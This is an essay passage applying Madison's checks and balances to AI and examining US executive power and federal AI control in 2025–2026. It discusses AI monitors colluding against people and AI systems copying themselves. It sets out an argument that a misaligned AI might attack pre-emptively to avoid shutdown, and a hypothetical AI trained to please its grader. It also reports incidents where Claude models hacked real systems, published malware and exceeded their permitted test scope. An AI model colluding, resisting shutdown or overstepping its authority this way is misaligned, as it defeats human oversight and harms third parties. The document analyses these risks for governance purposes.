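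The main threat to this plan is collusion, where AI systems meant to check one another cooperate against the people relying on them. Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) gives the strongest argument that designers can prevent it. In his proposal, competing AI models suggest plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, specialised agents carry out small steps, and separate systems monitor the results. He offers this as an alternative to the picture of one superintelligent agent that people must either trust or fight.

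Collusion is easier or harder depending on how designers arrange the systems:

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | Partial collusion is enough | One honest critic spoils it |
| Similarity | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives |
| Communication | Free | Limited to necessary channels |
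| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Limited to the task |

Drexler argues that developers still have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column. For example, several different proposals give better answers than one, and critics with different training find more mistakes. This argument is more careful than a general hope that AI systems will be jealous of one another, because it relies more on the structure of the task than on their ambition.

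Drexler's central claim concerns systems that answer questions, but the conditions for avoiding collusion are harder to maintain for agents that work for weeks, remember what they have done and negotiate with other agents. Separate memories and restricted communication cost money and make agents less useful. A company could decide that it is cheapest to run many copies of its best model and let them share information freely. He has shown that collusion is avoidable in principle for an important class of systems, but whether developers will avoid it depends on their incentives.

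The deeper difficulty for a Madisonian system is that an AI system might be able to copy itself. An ambitious human has to recruit allies, who have their own interests and may betray the plan. An AI system might instead run more copies of itself and coordinate with them. The copies could diverge as their experiences differ, and one might betray the others if it stood to gain. But it would be imprudent to rely on conflict among systems that started with the same goals.

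Rival systems with different goals might also bargain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that several superintelligent systems could cooperate closely enough to act as one, with humans outside the agreement. They might be able to make commitments by inspecting each other's code, which people could neither verify nor join. Each system would still have reason to fear domination by the others, and this could keep the peace among them. But that peace would do little to protect people who have no power of their own. European empires, for example, balanced one another for long periods while they colonised much of the world.

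### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which would give a misaligned system a different reason to behave. Their argument is about human safety and does not depend on AI being conscious.

Under present law, a developer may shut down or reprogram a misaligned system at any time. This gives the system a reason to attack first, and gives people a reason to attack before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

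Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A promise never to shut it down wouldn't be credible, because people would later have strong reasons to break it. Trade can make peace more attractive. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, but mutual attack remains one too, because neither side wants to stay peaceful while the other attacks. If an AI system owns property, a court could also fine it for breaking the rules.

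Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and write that including it would generally only require more exchanges. This is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. A 0.1% chance at each exchange that the relationship will end has the same effect. At one exchange a day, that is about a 31% chance each year. An AI system that doubted its rights would survive the next election might reasonably decide to attack now.

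The argument also works only if people have something to sell, and Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why they might. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour does better to pay an accountant $300 than to give up $500 of legal work. A vastly superior AI might hire people for the same reason if its scarcest resource were computer chips, which people do not need to live. Salib and Goldstein concede that if its scarcest resource were energy, which people do need, its incentive would be to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

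They accept that rights would not restrain a system powerful enough to win a conflict with trivial losses. They would also deny AI any right to copy itself freely, improve itself or keep comprehensive secrets, because each could upset the balance. Enforcing those limits requires overseers who can tell when a system has broken them. The evidence that trade promotes peace includes a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. That evidence may not apply to AI, because it comes from people, who are mortal and cannot copy themselves. The proposal is most plausible for AI systems strong enough to be dangerous but not strong enough to do without us.

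### What present systems resemble

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found two kinds of misalignment in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. It found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight.

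In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the incident and changed what it saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real did not meaningfully change its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. It proceeded much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

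The models in these incidents seem more like overzealous subordinates than rivals for power. That is still a problem for law-following AI, which must notice when an order or task would break the law and then stop. The incidents also don't rule out ambition, because each run involved one model working alone, and the absence of coordination is therefore weak evidence about what several would do together. Anthropic also acknowledges that it had earlier relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

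The September assessment left out a separate set of tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs of those tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error cannot explain every case of this behaviour. Nine such runs show that the behaviour was not a fluke, but they do not establish the model's motive.

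Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment running undetected through a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for the evaluation group METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. If a system is safe because it is weak, its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do with more power.

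An AI system could also be a poor check without wanting power. Suppose a system learned in training to please whoever grades its work, even when its users wanted something else. It would have the same defect as Madison's judge whose salary depends on the legislature. If the executive controlled the grading, it would be unwise to expect the system to refuse the executive's orders.

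## Whether existing constitutional checks are strong enough to rely on

Many constitutional scholars think Madison's design restrains American presidents poorly even without AI. If they are right, anyone who copies the design to govern AI is copying something that already works badly, and anyone who expects Congress and the courts to control the government's use of AI is relying on bodies that often fail to control the government. The two main explanations for this weakness differ on which part of a check is missing.

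### Party loyalty and public opinion

Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, law professors at Harvard and New York University, argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that members of Congress are loyal to their party before their branch, whereas Madison expected them to defend their branch. A senator from the president's party gains little by defending the Senate against him, and his failures may cost her the next election. Congress therefore resists the president when the other party controls it and mostly cooperates when his own party does. According to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, a single party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832.

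Levinson and Pildes do not expect judges to check a president when a friendly Congress fails to. Courts tend to uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or merely kept quiet, and a friendly Congress will do one or the other. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court relied on Congress's 2001 authorisation of force to uphold military detentions, though it also held that a detained citizen could contest the government's evidence. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strong judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary". The law professor Cass Sunstein admired the article but thought it overstated in places, because the Republican senator Arlen Specter had tried to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president, though Specter's efforts had little success.

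Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that Congress and the courts lack the time and expertise to use their formal powers well, so Congress delegates broad authority and the executive acts alone. In their view, fear of a public backlash restrains presidents instead. In *The Constitution in 2020*, Vermeule (2011) borrows a comparison from the historian Thomas Macaulay. Roman emperors ruled through a standing army, while Tudor monarchs faced weak legal limits but knew that the nation would use its strength against them if they pushed it too far. Vermeule thinks the presidency resembles both in part, except that voters elect presidents. He doesn't expect tyranny, and cites research that no democracy with an average income above about $6,000 (in 1995 dollars) had become authoritarian.

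AI makes this theory less comforting. A president whose orders AI carries out would need less cooperation from the nation, which would make him more like one of Macaulay's emperors. The public also has to learn of misconduct before it can react. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) points out that the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees and officers spoke up. An AI system built to protect government secrets would not speak up by default.

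Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, argues that law and politics restrain presidents together. In September 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to plead for legislation. The executive would be expected to dominate in a crisis on such a technical subject, but it had reached the limits of its legal authority and needed a vote. Posner and Vermeule reply that Congress gave way in the end. Huq's other example is harder to dismiss. Congress forbade the Pentagon to spend money on transferring detainees from Guantánamo Bay, which stopped President Obama from emptying the prison there.

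### The record of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second term has tested all of these views. *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (Carrier and Carothers, 2025) examines its first seven months as a case of executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader gradually removes the constraints on his own power. The paper finds aggrandizement inside the executive branch, in its dealings with Congress, the courts and the states, and in its pressure on the press, law firms and universities. Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the administration had illegally withheld appropriated money three times. Congress has more reason to defend its power over spending than any other power, but its Republican majorities largely acquiesced, as Levinson and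 Pildes would have predicted.

Carrier and Carothers also compared the United States with seven other countries and found that the American erosion was unusually fast but less severe than most. In El Salvador, the president's party removed every justice of the constitutional court. Poland's ruling party lowered the retirement age for judges to fill the Supreme Court with loyalists. Nothing comparable happened in the United States, where Congress and the courts kept their formal powers. This matters because formal powers are harder to restore than the motive to use them. An election can produce a Congress that wants to resist, but rebuilding a captured court may take years.

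Emergency powers are the hardest to take back. More than 40 national emergencies are still in force, and each lets the president use special powers that Congress wrote into other statutes. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. In 2019, both chambers voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the southern border, with twelve Republican senators joining the Democrats. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House could not override him.

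In April 2025, Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise them. Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress, and the Court had a conservative majority. Levinson and Pildes expect judges to defer in those conditions, so the ruling is good evidence against that part of their theory. Trump then imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different law, and V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes this as circumventing the Court. That seems too harsh, because a president who looks for another statute after losing in court still accepts that he needs one. But the ruling came about ten months after he imposed the original tariffs.

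In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down the legal protections that had kept presidents from freely dismissing the heads of independent agencies. This is a reasonable position, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. But it creates a problem for AI governance plans such as that of Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, who want independent boards with the power to revoke the government's AI deployments. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the members of any such board within the executive branch.

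Lower courts have ruled against the administration many times, with uneven results. Carrier and Carothers cite a July 2025 count of more than 160 lawsuits in which a judge had issued a substantive ruling. In a third of them, the administration faced accusations of flouting the court, sometimes by delaying or by reading the order very narrowly, though these accusations don't prove defiance. In June 2025, the Supreme Court also limited universal injunctions, which protect everyone affected by a policy, not only the people who sue. If an agency's AI system wrongly cancels benefits across the country, an injunction won by ten claimants may now protect only those ten, unless the others can join a class action.

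State governments are more independent than federal watchdogs because a president cannot dismiss a governor, but they are vulnerable because they depend on federal money. The administration froze federal funds to Maine after Governor Janet Mills refused to change the state's policies on transgender athletes. In June 2025, Trump also deployed California's National Guard against Governor Gavin Newsom's wishes. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency*, an early 2026 survey of political scientists, found that they saw improvement in judicial checks and in keeping the military out of politics. It suggests that the tariff ruling and the end of the domestic Guard deployments may explain this.

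The main ratings of US democracy fell sharply in 2025 and have since made a limited recovery. The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* (2026) grades whether the executive stays within the limits that Congress, the courts and the Constitution impose. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July survey of 568 political scientists.

| Source | Subject | Earlier rating | Later rating |
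|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Institute | Legislative constraints on the executive (0–1) | 0.86 in 2024 | 0.61 in 2025 |
| V-Dem Institute | Judicial constraints on the executive (0–1) | 0.90 in 2024 | 0.84 in 2025 |
| The Century Foundation | Executive stays within its constraints (0–4) | 3 in 2024 | 1 in 2025 |
| Bright Line Watch | US democracy overall (0–100) | 53 in April 2025 | 60 in July 2026 |

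In the July survey, 55% of the experts described a system with free elections and moderate checks, 41% described one with tilted elections and weak checks, and only 3% saw strong checks. These ratings all rest on the judgment of people who follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The most informative detail is that V-Dem's score for Congress fell about four times as far as its score for the courts, which suggests that Levinson and Pildes are more right about legislators than about judges.

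In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 Senate seats and an estimated 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). A month earlier, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, had found that Trump's approval was 30% and that 44% of voters described their vote as one against him. The election result fits Huq's view better than Posner and Vermeule's. Although Posner and Vermeule can cite it as a case of the public restraining a president, voters did so by electing a Congress, the institution the two scholars consider marginal, and low approval alone had not brought back the inspectors general.

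The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so we don't yet know whether it will resist Trump. Bright Line Watch (2026) said before the election that Democratic gains would probably make Congress resist him more forcefully. If Levinson and Pildes are right, Congress will do so whether or not his conduct changes, because committee chairs from the opposing party will have subpoena power and good reason to use it.

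### Federal control of AI models in 2026

Almost all federal action on AI in 2026 came before that election, while the president's party held both chambers. The June executive order on voluntary early access to AI models disclaims any licensing requirement. Congress could have objected by passing a law or attaching conditions to agency funding. It had the text of the order, but the benchmarking process was classified. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding details. A legislator who suspected favouritism towards one company would have had little evidence, and the majority had little political reason to issue subpoenas.

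On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The department did not need a vote in Congress, which had delegated the power years earlier. Anthropic had the clearest motive to object and presumably knew the most about the models, but its legal options were limited. Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary judicial review of agency action, which leaves a company with narrower grounds such as constitutional claims. Suing is also risky for a company that will need the same department's approval again. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, less time than many courts need to decide a contested case.

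The withdrawal may have been justified. If a model is dangerous, the government should be able to act before a lengthy hearing, and this episode shows that the executive can check an AI company very effectively. But it could use the same power to punish a company for the wrong reasons. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists government attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards against government misuse among recent strains on the rule of law. An official could threaten withdrawal for that purpose, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a response to a dangerous model without seeing the evidence.

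OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the government has in practice created a licensing system. If so, the executive sets the standard for a model, applies it and decides whether the company has met it. That comes close to the combination of powers Madison warned about, although companies can still sue and Congress can still change the law.

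The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Congress did not have to approve the accord, and courts can do little to enforce voluntary promises.

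Outside auditors could still be useful because they would see things that Congress and the public cannot. But a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace one who is too critical. Madison saw the same problem in letting a legislature set judges' pay. Audits would also be less useful if only the company and the White House received the reports, since they would help the executive check the companies without helping anyone check the executive.

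### Repairing the checks before AI spreads

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that the checks are already under strain, and so want legal and institutional limits on the executive's AI in place before agencies deploy it at scale. This is more persuasive than giving up on the checks because they are weak, since conditions are much easier to add to a system an agency has not yet bought than to one it depends on.

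Their agenda is a list of research questions, several of which suggest repairs to a specific part of a check. One is whether AI systems in the executive could automatically report abuses to Congress or comply with subpoenas, which would replace some of the information that human whistleblowers now provide. Levinson and Pildes's theory suggests that such a system should report to the senior member of the minority as well as the committee chair, because a chair from the president's party may not pursue the report. Levinson and Pildes themselves proposed giving the minority party oversight tools when one party controls the government.

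O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether the executive's AI could comply automatically with court orders. This would help with the delays and narrow readings of 2025, but it is difficult because orders are often ambiguous and a higher court may suspend them within hours. The safest version would probably be a limited one that stops when a judge clearly orders it to and keeps a record the judge can inspect.

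Judges have often deferred to the executive because agencies know more about technical subjects. If AI gave judges and legislators comparable expertise, that justification would weaken. This is one of the few ways AI could strengthen an existing check without requiring anyone to show more courage, although the executive would still have its secret evidence.

The most serious practical objection is that a president can veto limits on the presidency. Madison's contemporaries valued the veto as a defence against an overbearing legislature, but it also lets presidents keep powers that earlier Congresses gave them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. With 255 House seats and 54 Senate seats, Democrats would need about 35 Republican representatives and 13 Republican senators. An ambitious statute on the executive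 branch's use of AI is therefore unlikely to survive a veto before 2029.

Congress has ways to constrain a president who would veto limits on AI. Without the president's signature, it can hold hearings and refuse to fund a new system. It can also attach limits to a bill the president needs. Obama objected to the ban on Guantánamo transfers but signed the 2011 defence bill that contained it. A condition on money for military AI could work the same way, though a president who is willing to withhold funds illegally may be willing to spend them illegally too. Congress could also write limits that take effect only in January 2029. Neither party knows who will be president then, so each would have some reason to support the limits.

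Defenders of the existing checks can also argue that a partial check is worth having because it delays abuse. The tariff case shows that the value of such a check depends on the kind of act. The government can refund an unlawful tariff after ten months, but it cannot undo a cyberattack. Replacing an agency's staff with AI falls in between, because the agency has to buy the systems, test them and transfer the work. A lawsuit that delays the replacement for a year has a fair chance of pushing it past an election, since House elections are held every two years. The delay is worth much less if the agency has already dismissed everyone who could do the work without AI.
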